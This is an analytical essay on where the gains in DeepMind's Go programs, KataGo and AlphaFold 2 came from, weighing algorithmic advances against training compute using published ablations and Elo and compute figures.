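Silver and colleagues tested the network's design separately from the training loop. They trained four designs on the same 2 million self-play games from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero. Each design used either the old convolutional architecture or residual blocks, and either separate policy and value networks or a combined one. They then rated the programs by playing them against one another, with the same search and five seconds a move.

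Switching to a residual network added more than 600 Elo, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. The residual network was also deeper, with 39 layers in its main part compared with 12, so the test doesn't show how much of the first gain came from the residual blocks and how much from the added depth.

Merging the networks saved time, because the program ran one large network per position instead of two. *ELF OpenGo* found that doubling the number of simulations added about 200 Elo to its final model. If merging roughly doubled AlphaGo Zero's simulations and the same figure applied, speed would account for about a third of the gain. Silver and colleagues thought the gain came more from training one network on both tasks, which forced it to learn features useful for both.

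They also compared human games with self-play. A network of the same design learned to predict moves from the KGS games, and both programs then played with search at 0.4 seconds a move. The human-trained program was better at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours. It did so while predicting professional players' moves less often, 49.0% of the time compared with 54.3%. It was better at predicting who won those professional games. (One sentence in the preprint states the opposite, but the paper's own table of errors gives 0.177 for the self-taught network and 0.207 for the human-trained one.)

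This shows that self-play was better than imitation alone, but the two networks also differed in their training targets. The human-trained network learned only which move a person had played in each position, while the self-taught one learned how much of the search had gone to each possible move. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues found that training on this fuller target added about 50 Elo, even when both kinds of target came from the same search.

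AlphaGo Master provides a better test of whether human knowledge held the program back. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, Master had the same network design, training algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero, but it first learned from human games and kept the hand-made features and rollouts. In the tournament with five seconds per move, the version that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. So about 77% of the gain came while DeepMind was still using human knowledge.

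Even the remaining 327 points may not come from dropping human games, since the paper doesn't show that the two programs received the same amount of training. There is also some doubt about how much Master relied on human games. According to Okun, David Silver told an audience in May 2017 that the version then playing Ke Jie had trained entirely on games played by earlier versions of AlphaGo. Both accounts could be true if the human influence came only through those earlier versions, or if DeepMind had retrained the program since January.

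This weakens one reading of Yudkowsky's argument, since most of AlphaGo Zero's improvement seems to have come from a better network and from learning from search. One simplification did help AlphaGo Zero, which was merging the policy and value networks.

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 Elo, nearly as strong as the full program that had beaten Fan Hui (3,144). Search added 2,130 points, but looking ahead accounts for only part of that gain. The program also used the network's value output when it searched, whereas without search it chose moves from the move probabilities alone.

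These ratings can't simply be added. The tournament included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo would have been unrealistically high. The test of network designs compared closely related programs, so its two gains of about 600 points may be inflated.

### What AlphaZero left out

AlphaGo Zero still contained some assumptions that held for Go but not for other games. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues describe how they removed or changed them:

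- AlphaGo Zero predicted a win or a loss. AlphaZero predicted the expected result, which allows for draws.
- AlphaGo Zero rotated and reflected positions to get more training data and to average out errors during search. AlphaZero did neither, because chess pawns, for example, move in only one direction.
- DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings for Go. AlphaZero used the same settings for every game, except that the amount of random noise depended on the usual number of legal moves.
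- AlphaZero always played with its latest network, without first checking that it could beat the previous best.

The last change made training simpler but had little to do with the differences between games. Anthony and colleagues had also found that they didn't need such a check in Hex.

AlphaZero still had the exact rules, which it used to work out the position after each move in its search. Programmers also chose how to represent each game. The network had 362 possible outputs for Go, 4,672 for chess and 11,259 for shogi. These choices do not seem to have mattered much, since listing the chess and shogi moves differently gave almost the same final strength after slightly slower training.

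Monte Carlo tree search suited neural networks in all three games because it averages the network's evaluations of many positions. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors then tend to cancel out. Traditional chess programs instead assume best play by both sides and pass the value of a single final position back up the tree, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move.

AlphaZero's 60–40 win over the three-day AlphaGo Zero is worth about 70 Elo points. AlphaZero had trained on more than four times as many games as its opponent, so the win does not show that the removed parts had been doing harm. DeepMind didn't test the changes one at a time or train AlphaZero for as long as the 40-day AlphaGo Zero. The changes made the method more general, and the Go result suggests only that they did not weaken it much. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) announced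 a full evaluation in the journal *Science*, which they said confirmed and updated the early results.

### What was new and what was borrowed

Most of the techniques in these programs came from other work. Go programmers had used Monte Carlo tree search since 2006, and AlphaGo's formula for selecting moves during the search was a variant of one C. D. Rosin published in 2011. The method for improving the policy network through self-play dated from 1992. Residual blocks came from image recognition, and another researcher was applying a version of them to Go at about the same time. Learning by self-play was even older and had produced a master-level backgammon program in the 1990s, but Go programs that learned this way had stayed at a weak amateur level.

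In 2014, researchers trained a network to copy the choices of a tree search in Atari games. They did not use the trained network to improve the search, so the process stopped after one round.

Anthony and colleagues completed the loop independently of DeepMind and called it expert iteration. In their terms, the search is an expert and the network is an apprentice that learns to imitate it and then helps it search better. They published their first version, which had only a policy network, after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper was published. By then they had also developed value networks and combined the policy and value outputs in one network, but they published that work later.

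The method achieved large gains with little computation. Adding a trained policy network to a plain Hex search let it win 97% of games against the same search without the network. With twice as many simulations instead, the plain search won only 56%. The network added about 600 Elo points and the doubling about 42. If every further doubling helped equally, the plain search would need about 14 doublings, or some 16,000 times as many simulations, to match the network. This comparison leaves out the computation spent on training, and the network also made each simulation take about twice as long.

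Their final program, which started with no knowledge beyond the rules, won 75% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 simulations per move. But the games were on a 9×9 board, smaller than the usual tournament sizes, and they did not have access to the newer MoHex 2.0.

DeepMind's original contribution in 2016 was a value network good enough for the full Go board, together with a search that combined it with a policy network and rollouts. In 2017 the company showed that a loop of search and training could take a program from random play to far beyond human level at Go. A small university group was also able to build such a loop, although it had read the 2016 paper and built on its value network. The group estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as the group's own program.

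## How much compute a given strength at Go has needed

AlphaGo Zero played on far less hardware than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, but its training took a great deal of compute. Judging how much of the gain came from better methods requires knowing how much compute each level of strength needed, both in play and in training.

### Hardware during play

DeepMind calls its first two versions AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, after the opponents they beat. Silver and Hassabis list the chips that each version used in play. The ratings come from the AlphaGo Zero paper:

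| Version | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days of training) | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Silver and Hassabis attribute the fall in power consumption first to better hardware and later to better algorithms, which fits the table. Between Fan and Lee, DeepMind switched from GPUs to its own TPUs, and the chips' rated power fell from over 40,000 watts to about 10,000. Master ran on a twelfth as many TPUs as Lee and was 1,119 Elo points stronger.

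*ELF OpenGo* measured a gain of 200 Elo per doubling of search. At that rate, Master's 1,119-point lead over Lee is worth between five and six doublings, or nearly 50 times as much search. Master also used a twelfth of the chips, so it played roughly 600 times as efficiently as Lee. This estimate could be far off, because the older AlphaGo gained much less from extra hardware. Twenty times as many chips had given the 2015 version only about 210 points, so perhaps no amount of hardware would have brought Lee up to Master's level.

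Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which ran on 176 GPUs, so the computation needed to play at a professional level fell greatly in two years. This comparison excludes the computation used for training.

### What AlphaGo Zero cost to train

In its 2018 survey *AI and Compute*, OpenAI estimated how much computation was used to train well-known AI systems. AlphaGo Zero had the highest estimate, 300,000 times that of AlexNet. The unit is the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for a day. AlexNet took a little under 0.006 petaflop/s-days, so AlphaGo Zero took about 1,700. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

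As *ELF OpenGo* points out, DeepMind never said how many machines played AlphaGo Zero's training games. But one can estimate the work from the games themselves. The version trained for three days had a network of 20 residual blocks. Each block contains two layers, and at each of the 361 points on the board each layer combines 256 numbers from each of 9 neighbouring points into 256 new ones. Evaluating one position therefore takes about

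$$20 \times 2 \times 9 \times 256^2 \times 361 \approx 8.5 \times 10^9$$

multiplications, and about as many additions. With 4.9 million games, some 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, the network evaluated about 1.2 trillion positions. This comes to 2 × 10^22 operations, or about 230 petaflop/s-days. The 40-day version had a network twice as deep and trained for 13 times as long, so OpenAI's figure of around 1,700 for AlphaGo Zero looks reasonable.

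AlphaGo Zero used a new method and a record amount of compute. The largest of OpenAI's worked examples from the previous year was Google's translation system, which used 79 petaflop/s-days, about a twentieth as much as AlphaGo Zero.

That increase was close to the trend at the time. OpenAI found that the training computation of leading systems had been doubling every 3.4 months since about 2012, or growing 11- to 12-fold a year. Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years, and at that pace a 300,000-fold increase would have taken 36 years instead of five. Much of the seemingly sudden progress in AI between 2012 and 2017 therefore coincided with a sudden rise in computation, as Christiano's view would suggest. OpenAI attributed the rise mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. It thought the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware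 that had cost a few million dollars.

The effects of method and compute are hard to separate because AlphaGo Zero's method made unusually good use of many chips. Thousands of machines can play separate games at the same time, whereas the image networks of a few years earlier gained little from training on more than about a hundred GPUs. OpenAI lists expert iteration, the loop of search and training, among the techniques that raised the limit on how many chips training could use effectively.

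### From 5,000 TPUs to 28 GPUs

Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, puts AlphaZero's training at about 41 TPU-years, equivalent to 5,000 TPUs running for three days. On the same number of TPUs, the 34-hour run in DeepMind's 2017 paper would take about 19 TPU-years.

AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40, but it may not have learned more efficiently. It played 21 million training games with 800 simulations a move, against 4.9 million with 1,600, so it did about twice as much searching. It may have matched AlphaGo Zero well before its training ended. The AlphaZero paper gives eight hours as the time AlphaZero needed to pass AlphaGo Lee, a much weaker program, though *ELF OpenGo* gives it as the time needed to match AlphaGo Zero. In a 2020 study of algorithmic efficiency for OpenAI, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown nevertheless count Go among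 the fields where efficiency improved faster than in image recognition, where the training computation needed for a fixed accuracy had halved about every 17 months.

Two other programs can be compared more directly because both were trained on the same model of GPU, Nvidia's V100. Facebook's ELF OpenGo followed AlphaZero's method closely on 2,000 of these GPUs and reached its final strength after 13 or 14 days, or about 74 GPU-years. KataGo, a free program that David Wu developed at the trading firm Jane Street, also started from random play and used no human games. It trained for 19 days in 2019 on at most 28 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years, and then won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo. KataGo therefore reached slightly greater strength with about a fiftieth of the computation. Wu also counted the positions each program's network had evaluated, adjusting for the size of the network, and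 again found a factor of about 50.

KataGo's efficiency advantage was smaller over Leela Zero, for which volunteers generated training games on their own computers over several years. Wu estimates that KataGo was about 10 times as efficient. He thinks this comparison favours Leela Zero, because its final network was twice as deep as KataGo's and it also learned from some of ELF OpenGo's games, whose compute he did not count. Even so, much of the factor of 50 may reflect inefficiency in ELF OpenGo's run rather than KataGo's improvement over the best earlier replication.

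KataGo's run also gives the clearest record of what each level of play costs. Its network grew in four stages, and Wu rated the strongest version of each size, setting ELF OpenGo at about zero. The GPU-days below follow from the number of chips in use at the time:

| Network size | Days of training | GPU-days, approximate | Elo relative to ELF OpenGo | Rough strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks | 0.75 | 15 | −1,276 | strong or top amateur |
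| 10 blocks | 1.75 | 35 | −850 | strong professional |
| 15 blocks | 7.5 | 190 | −329 | superhuman |
| 20 blocks | 19 | 510 | +76 | superhuman |

In 2019, training a Go program as strong as a good professional took about five weeks of GPU time. KataGo reached superhuman play with at most 190 GPU-days, whereas ELF OpenGo took 18,000 GPU-days (nine days on 2,000 GPUs).

"Superhuman" here describes ordinary games, since researchers later found odd strategies that beat KataGo. Jane Street describes an early sign of this limit. Every strong program, including KataGo, misread the 120th problem in a Japanese collection of 1713 because its shapes are so unusual. It is often called the hardest Go problem ever composed. Wu then trained KataGo for another week on 28 GPUs, starting about 70% of its games from positions in that problem. Afterward, KataGo handled the problem well and suggested new moves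 in the main line. The extra training for this one problem took nearly 200 GPU-days, more than a third of what KataGo had needed to learn the whole game.

### What KataGo changed

AlphaZero learns to judge who is winning from only one result per game. Shorter searches would allow more games, but training the policy network requires long searches, because a short one rarely finds anything better than the network's own suggestion. KataGo gets around this by varying the length of the search. At first it searched 600 positions on a random quarter of its moves and 100 on the others, and it trained only on the positions with a full search. That averages 225 per move, so with the same amount of search it could play about 2.7 times as many games as it could by searching 600 every time.

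The random noise in AlphaZero's search is there to turn up unexpected moves, but sometimes a good move looks bad at first sight and the search drops it at once. KataGo therefore guarantees every move it tries a minimum number of visits,

$$n = \sqrt{2PN}$$

where $P$ is the move's probability, including the noise, and $N$ is the total number of visits so far. A move with a probability of 1% gets at least three or four visits out of 600. If it still looks bad, KataGo removes those forced visits from the training target, so the network doesn't learn to suggest bad moves that the search only tried as an experiment.

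Wu made two more changes that could apply to other games. Convolutional layers combine information from neighbouring points, so information from one corner takes many layers to reach another. KataGo adds global pooling layers, which compute averages and maxima over the whole board and pass them to every point. This helps in Go because some local fights depend on threats elsewhere. KataGo also predicts the opponent's next move as well as its own, as Facebook's darkforest had done when learning from human games.

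Two other changes rely on knowledge of Go. KataGo predicts who will own each point at the end of the game and the winning margin. If a player loses because a group in one corner dies, AlphaZero's network is trained only on the loss and needs many games to learn the cause. KataGo's network is also corrected on its prediction for that corner. Wu also gave the network some hand-made inputs, such as the number of empty points next to a group and whether a ladder will capture it.

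To measure these changes, Wu trained KataGo again for about two days at a time, leaving out one of them each time. The complete program reached 1,329 Elo on the scale for these runs. The last column gives how many times as long the complete program would have needed, had it lacked that change, to reach the same rating:

| Change left out | Elo after about two days | Extra training needed |
|---|---|---|
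| Varying the length of search | 1,242 | 1.37 times |
| Forced visits, removed from the target | 1,276 | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's move | 1,255 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1,139 | 1.65 times |
| Hand-made inputs and faster endings | 1,168 | 1.55 times |

The factors for the first four changes multiply to about 3.6 and those for the two that rely on Go to about 2.6, for a total of about 9.1. Multiplying them assumes that each change helps as much with the others as without them, and DeepMind's ablations of AlphaGo showed that this can be wrong. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low, because several of the changes were helping more and more when he stopped the runs.

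These results qualify Yudkowsky's point that AlphaGo Zero did better without human knowledge. KataGo also needed no human games, but it learned faster once a programmer had given it information about ladders and ownership. Still, even ownership suggests a general lesson, since Wu proposes that whenever a result depends on several smaller ones, predicting those too probably helps.

### The rest of the saving

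The six measured changes leave a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Some of it came from starting with a small network. Wu treats the compute needed to evaluate a position as proportional to the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, so KataGo's first network needed about a twenty-fourth as much as its last. Given the number of games played at each size, using the full network throughout would have taken about 1.7 times as much compute for the same games. Leela Zero had also grown its network in this way, which may be one reason it came closer to KataGo than ELF OpenGo did.

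ELF OpenGo also ran 1,600 simulations per move, whereas the longest fixed search Wu tested used 600. Wu suspects that engineering differences explain some of the gap too, but he lacked the resources to check by repeating the older runs on thousands of chips.

Bug fixes and better settings can matter as much as any of the named techniques. An earlier KataGo run, in February 2019, lasted a week on up to 35 GPUs. According to Jane Street, the June run had "some major bugfixes and minor optimizations" and overtook it in little more than three days, on less hardware. The June run was therefore two to three times as efficient. The 1.4 GPU-years exclude the February run and the experiments before it, just as the estimates for AlphaGo Zero exclude DeepMind's unpublished attempts.

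### How strength rises with compute

If strength jumped at particular amounts of compute, a program could break the trend without any new idea. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) tested for such jumps in Hex, which can be played on boards of any size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions of them during training, and had the versions for each board size play one another. The Hex program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so he could also measure how far each version was from perfect play. The study took about 600 GPU-hours.

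Jones looked at the best version that anyone could have trained with each amount of compute. Strength was no better than random play up to a threshold, then rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute until the program played perfectly. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Jones found no sudden spikes in strength, though he had wondered whether they would appear as the networks learned some key idea. He could also predict the results for large boards from those for small ones.

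These smooth curves fit Christiano's argument that the size of a jump depends on how suddenly somebody raises spending. They are also consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, because Jones held the method fixed and varied only the size and length of training, and a better method would shift the whole curve.

Jones also varied how long the trained programs searched. On the 9×9 board, a program given ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until it needed hardly any. This helps explain how AlphaGo Zero could play so well on 4 TPUs. If the same ratio held in Go, the 600-fold reduction in compute during play from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master would take about 230 times as much training. DeepMind published too little about training either version to show whether it used that much, but part of Master's apparent efficiency may come from more training.

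The slope varies a good deal from game to game. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, another game of making lines. They found that the odds of winning rise as a power of training compute $C$, so the expected score of program $i$ against program $j$ is

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + (C_j/C_i)^{\alpha}}$$

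where $\alpha$ was about 0.55 in both games. A program with ten times its opponent's compute would then score 78%. Jones's 500 Elo per tenfold corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 1.25, which gives 95%. Neumann and Gros could not say why Hex was so different, though Jones had made his networks deeper as well as wider. KataGo's four stages suggest a still steeper slope in Go, nearly 900 Elo for every tenfold increase, although its larger networks also did more computation per evaluation when Wu tested them.

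Neumann and Gros then asked how best to use a fixed amount of compute. A larger network learns more from each game, but each game takes more compute to play. When they trained networks until further training stopped helping, strength rose with the number of parameters to the power 0.88. Dividing the exponent for compute, 0.55, by 0.88 implies that the best network size should grow with compute to the power of about 0.62, which matched their results. Extended to the amounts of compute DeepMind used, the rule implies that the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to a hundred times too small.

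That would mean DeepMind wasted a lot of compute, but the extrapolation is long, from networks with at most a few hundred neurons per layer playing simple games to residual networks playing Go. Smaller networks also evaluate positions faster, which matters when time per move is limited. Neumann and Gros point to DeepMind's training curves as a hint that they may be right, since both programs improved very little late in training.

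Larger networks don't always play better. In a follow-up, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that strength at checkers and Oware, an African game of capturing seeds, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. In these games the board empties towards the end, so the same few final positions keep coming up. The largest Oware networks learned those easy positions better but lost some of what they had learned about openings, where good judgement matters more. Neumann and Gros think this caused the decline, but removing late moves from the training data did not fix it. Go games end with a full board and don't converge on the same few positions, so the problem may not arise in Go.

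### Efficiency since 2019

KataGo kept improving after Wu's paper. According to its developers' training history, its third run began in December 2019 and overtook the 19-day run in 12 to 14 days on 28 GPUs. They estimate that it was 1.5 to 2 times as efficient. The run lasted 157 days and used about 18 GPU-years, 13 times as much as the previous run. The best network's rating rose from 908 to 1,919 Elo with the same number of positions searched, though each evaluation took twice as much compute.

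Part of that rise was abrupt because the developers reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network. The strongest network gained only 3 points between day 117 and day 145, then another 229 within 12 days of the reduction. Someone who saw only the released versions might have thought this gain came from a new idea.

The compute needed to play at a given strength also fell. A 15-block network from the third run scored 935, slightly more than the best 20-block network of 2019, with well under half the compute per evaluation. In 2021 Wu, posting as lightvector, reported in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* that better search had added about 75 Elo with the same network. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page offers a 6-block network from April 2025 that may match many of the older 10-block ones when both search the same number of positions, and it runs much faster. KataGo's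 public training run, which began in November 2020, was still going in 2026, when the developers also added support for transformers.

Training efficiency in Go therefore improved in many steps, none of which Wu measured at even a factor of two. They came so close together that on a graph by year they would still look like a jump. AlphaZero's first results and KataGo's 19-day run were only 18 months apart. At the pace that OpenAI found in image recognition, a tenfold saving would have taken nearly five years and a fiftyfold one eight. KataGo was thus somewhere between three and six and a half years early, depending on whether one compares it with Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. (Go has no longer record of its own to use as a baseline.)

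The largest drop was in the compute needed to play, between AlphaGo Lee and Master, and part of it may have come from more training. The V100 was already on sale in 2017, so KataGo's training method could have run on a few dozen of that year's chips if anyone had known it. In hindsight, this was a compute overhang. DeepMind reached this strength first with a much less efficient method and thousands of chips, and others took about two years to find out how little of that hardware was necessary.

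## How AlphaFold 2 works and where its gain came from

AlphaGo Zero could generate as many training games as DeepMind's chips could play. No program can generate true protein structures that way, so AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from structures that experimenters had solved. It also used the sequences of related proteins from other species, which are far more plentiful than solved structures.

### What related sequences show about shape

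Humans, fish and yeast often have versions of the same protein, inherited from a common ancestor. These versions differ in their amino acids at many positions but usually fold in much the same way. In a multiple sequence alignment, researchers write them one above another, so each column contains the amino acids at one position.

Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein and attract each other because one has a positive charge and the other a negative one. If a mutation makes the positive one negative, the two repel each other and the fold may fail. A second mutation that makes the partner positive restores the attraction. Natural selection tends to remove organisms with only one of the two changes, so over millions of years the two columns vary together, even if the positions are hundreds of places apart along the chain.

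An invented alignment of four species shows the pattern, with only the charges written out:

| Species | Position 12 | Position 80 | Position 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | − | + |
| B | + | − | − |
| C | − | + | + |
| D | − | + | − |

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one column helps to predict another:

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Positions 12 and 80 show only two combinations, each in half of the species. Each combination contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5, for a total of 1 bit. Positions 12 and 45 show all four combinations equally often, so every logarithm is zero and the total is 0 bits. Positions 12 and 80 may well touch, but the alignment gives no reason to think that 12 and 45 do.

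Real alignments are much noisier. If one amino acid touches a second and the second touches a third, the first and third can vary together without touching. Closely related species also share many changes simply because they inherited them. Researchers developed statistical methods to separate direct correlations from indirect ones. *Starting at Go*, an article on machine learning in protein prediction, dates the shift toward these methods to around 2010, when it was becoming clear that physical simulation alone would not reach atomic accuracy.

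### How the first AlphaFold built a structure

The programs that did well in 2018 treated these correlations as a kind of image, using a neural network to convert a map of which positions vary together into a map of how far apart they are. *Before and after AlphaFold2*, a review of the field, reports that DeepMind's first version of AlphaFold used a convolutional network that took features of the alignment and gave, for every pair of amino acids, a probability for each range of distances. A separate output predicted the angles along the backbone. The program combined these predictions into a single score for any proposed structure, then adjusted the structure in small steps in the direction that improved the score fastest.

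Leaving out the angles, such a score looks like this:

$$V(x) = -\sum_{i<j}\log p_{ij}\big(\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of amino acid $i$, and $p_{ij}$ is the network's probability for the distance between $i$ and $j$. If the network gives 60% to a distance of 8 ångströms and 10% to 12, that pair adds 0.51 to the score at 8 ångströms and 2.30 at 12. Moving the two from 12 to 8 ångströms apart lowers, and so improves, the pair's score, but it also changes their distances to the other amino acids. The predicted distances may not fit any possible shape, in which case the fitting step can only find a compromise.

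The network had learned to predict distances, and a separate procedure fitted the structure to them, so training never corrected the network for errors in the finished structure.

### Two tables that update each other

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of AlphaFold 2. The program first searches sequence databases for relatives of the protein and aligns their sequences. It also looks for a few solved structures of similar proteins to use as templates. A single network then predicts the positions of the atoms from these inputs, so training can adjust every part of the network according to the error in the final structure.

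The network sets up two tables from these inputs. The alignment table has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position. The pair table has an entry for each ordered pair of positions, so it has 90,000 entries for a protein of 300 amino acids. Each entry in either table is a list of numbers that the network repeatedly revises.

A stack of 48 blocks, which DeepMind calls the Evoformer, does the revising. In every block, information passes from the alignment to the pairs and back. In the first direction, the block multiplies features of position $i$ by features of position $j$ within each sequence $s$ and adds up the results:

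$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + W\sum_s a_{si}\otimes b_{sj}$$

The entry for the pair is $z_{ij}$, the lists $a$ and $b$ come from the alignment table, and $W$ is a set of learned weights. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. Suppose the only feature in the invented alignment is charge, written as +1 or −1. The products for positions 12 and 80 are then −1 in all four species and sum to −4, while those for positions 12 and 45 are 1, −1, −1 and 1 and sum to zero. The network can therefore compute something like the older statistics, but it learns which features to correlate.

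The return path uses attention, the transformer's core operation. In attention, each position collects information from other positions in learned proportions, and the pair table raises or lowers those proportions. Once the entry for positions 12 and 80 indicates that they are close, the next pass over the alignment can give more weight to what those two columns have in common, which may reveal further contacts. Earlier networks moved information from the alignment to the pairs only once.

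### Why the network works on triangles

The distances between three points limit one another. For any amino acids $i$, $j$ and $k$,

$$|d_{ik}-d_{kj}| \;\le\; d_{ij} \;\le\; d_{ik}+d_{kj}$$

If $i$ is 5 ångströms from $k$, and $k$ is 6 from $j$, then $i$ and $j$ must be between 1 and 11 ångströms apart. If the estimated distance between $i$ and $j$ is 20, at least one of the three distances is wrong. In the first AlphaFold, such conflicts remained until the fitting step. The Evoformer has two operations that let the network resolve them earlier.

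The simpler operation, the triangle multiplicative update, revises each pair by going through every possible third amino acid:

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + \sum_k a_{ik}\odot b_{jk}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists number by number, and $a$ and $b$ now come from the pair table. The actual version also rescales the result. The second operation updates the entry for $i$ and $j$ with information from the entries for $i$ and each $k$, using weights that depend on the third side, between $j$ and $k$.

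Both operations combine information about the three sides of each triangle, but neither forces the distances to be consistent. The network learns to make them consistent during training. The operations take a lot of computation, because a protein of 384 amino acids has about 57 million ordered triples.

### From pairs to atoms

The second part of the network, the structure module, treats each amino acid's backbone as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way. The module then moves and turns them, and it may pull neighbours in the chain apart. If the chain had to stay connected, turning one bond in the middle would swing half the protein around. Because the pieces are loose, the module can correct every region at once. Late in training, DeepMind adds a penalty for broken bonds, and a standard physics program repairs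 any that remain in the finished prediction.

To work out the moves, the module uses invariant point attention. Each amino acid has a few imaginary points attached to it at learned positions. How much amino acid $i$ takes in from amino acid $j$ depends partly on how close their points are:

$$w_{ij} \propto \exp\Big(q_i\cdot k_j + b_{ij} - c\sum_p \lVert T_i u_i^p - T_j v_j^p\rVert^2\Big)$$

The first term is ordinary attention, and the second comes from the pair table. In the third, $u$ and $v$ are the imaginary points, and $T_i$ converts from the coordinates of piece $i$ to those shared by the whole protein. Rotating the protein leaves all the distances between points unchanged, so the proportions don't change either. A network without this property would have to learn that rotating a protein doesn't change its shape.

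The training error uses the same idea. For each piece, the procedure aligns the predicted structure with the true one at that piece, measures how far each atom is from its true position, and caps large errors. Unlike a list of distances between atoms, this measure distinguishes a structure from its mirror image.

### Recycling and self-distillation

AlphaFold 2 feeds its output back into the network and runs it again, which DeepMind calls recycling. Four passes through 48 blocks give 192 intermediate stages. To see the predicted structure at each stage, Jumper and colleagues trained an extra structure module for every block. The network found the right structure for one bacterial transport protein within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the structure several times and needed nearly the full depth.

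DeepMind also used the network to enlarge its own training data, a procedure called self-distillation. An initial model predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences that had no known structure, and the researchers kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from experiments.

The new model could learn from the first model's predictions because the first model had made them from full alignments, while the new one was trained to reach the same answers from cropped proteins and thinned-out alignments. AlphaGo Zero's search played a similar part, but there the rules of Go determined who had won, whereas the only check on the extra protein structures was the first model's own confidence.

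### One idea or many

Jumper and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the network and tested each version on 87 domains from CASP14 and on 2,261 other proteins with few similar known structures. They conclude that a variety of mechanisms contribute to the accuracy, and describe the gain from recycling as marked and that from self-distillation as considerable. Networks with only one of the two triangle operations were still highly accurate, but networks with both were more accurate.

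For parts outside the core of the network, DeepMind gives exact effects on the CASP14 targets. The later rows come from the account of the contest in which Jumper and colleagues describe how they ran the program:

| Change | Effect on average GDT_TS |
|---|---|
| Leaving out BFD, a large database of protein families | −0.4 |
| Leaving out MGnify, a database of sequences from environmental samples | −0.7 |
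| Leaving out both databases | −6.1 |
| Submitting the most confident of five predictions, not an average one | +0.69 |
| Correcting three targets by hand, compared with the automatic program at the time | +1.14 |
| The same corrections, compared with the automatic program at the end of the contest | +0.01 |

Removing either database alone lowers accuracy by less than a point, but removing both lowers it by six. Either database can largely make up for the loss of the other, as the value network and rollouts could in AlphaGo. The triangle operations seem to overlap in the same way. Tests that remove one part at a time can therefore make every part look unnecessary.

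Small changes in training sometimes had large effects on predictions for individual proteins. One protein in the contest, from a virus that infects bacteria, was 2,180 amino acids long, while the network had trained on stretches of 256. On the full chain, parts of the prediction collapsed, and one domain scored 53. After DeepMind trained the network further on stretches of 384, the same domain scored 82.

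Most of the important parts are there to let the alignment, the distances and the three-dimensional structure correct one another inside the network. Jumper, Evans and colleagues' slides for the CASP14 meeting, *AlphaFold 2* (2020), list building geometry into the network, instead of into a search around it, among the things that went well. Researchers had to invent several operations to carry out what could be called a single idea, and the published tests give no sign that any one of those operations accounts for most of the gain.

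### Structures and sequences that others had collected

By the time AlphaFold 2 appeared, experimenters had solved the structures of around 100,000 different proteins and deposited them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Without this archive, DeepMind would have had almost nothing to train on.

The archive explains why a program like AlphaFold 2 was possible in 2020 and not in 1990, but it doesn't explain the improvement over the first AlphaFold. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 only on structures released by 30 April 2018, about when the 2018 contest began, so it learned from almost no structures that were unavailable to the first AlphaFold. It could look up newer structures as templates, but templates helped little. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) notes that, in DeepMind's own tests, they mattered only when the alignment was thin or missing.

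Sequences matter more. Accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences and improves only slightly beyond about 100. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape, but can then refine that shape largely without it. Many proteins have so few known relatives that the size of the databases determines whether they reach the threshold, which is why a few targets lost more than 20 points when DeepMind removed some of the data. BFD alone covers 2.2 billion sequences, many from soil and sea water, and exists only because reading DNA has become cheap.

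The other groups in the contest could use almost all of this data. DeepMind's slides describe the inputs as "All publicly available data", and several rival teams also used BFD. The data was essential, but shared data can't explain DeepMind's lead over the other groups.

### Compute, people and borrowed ideas

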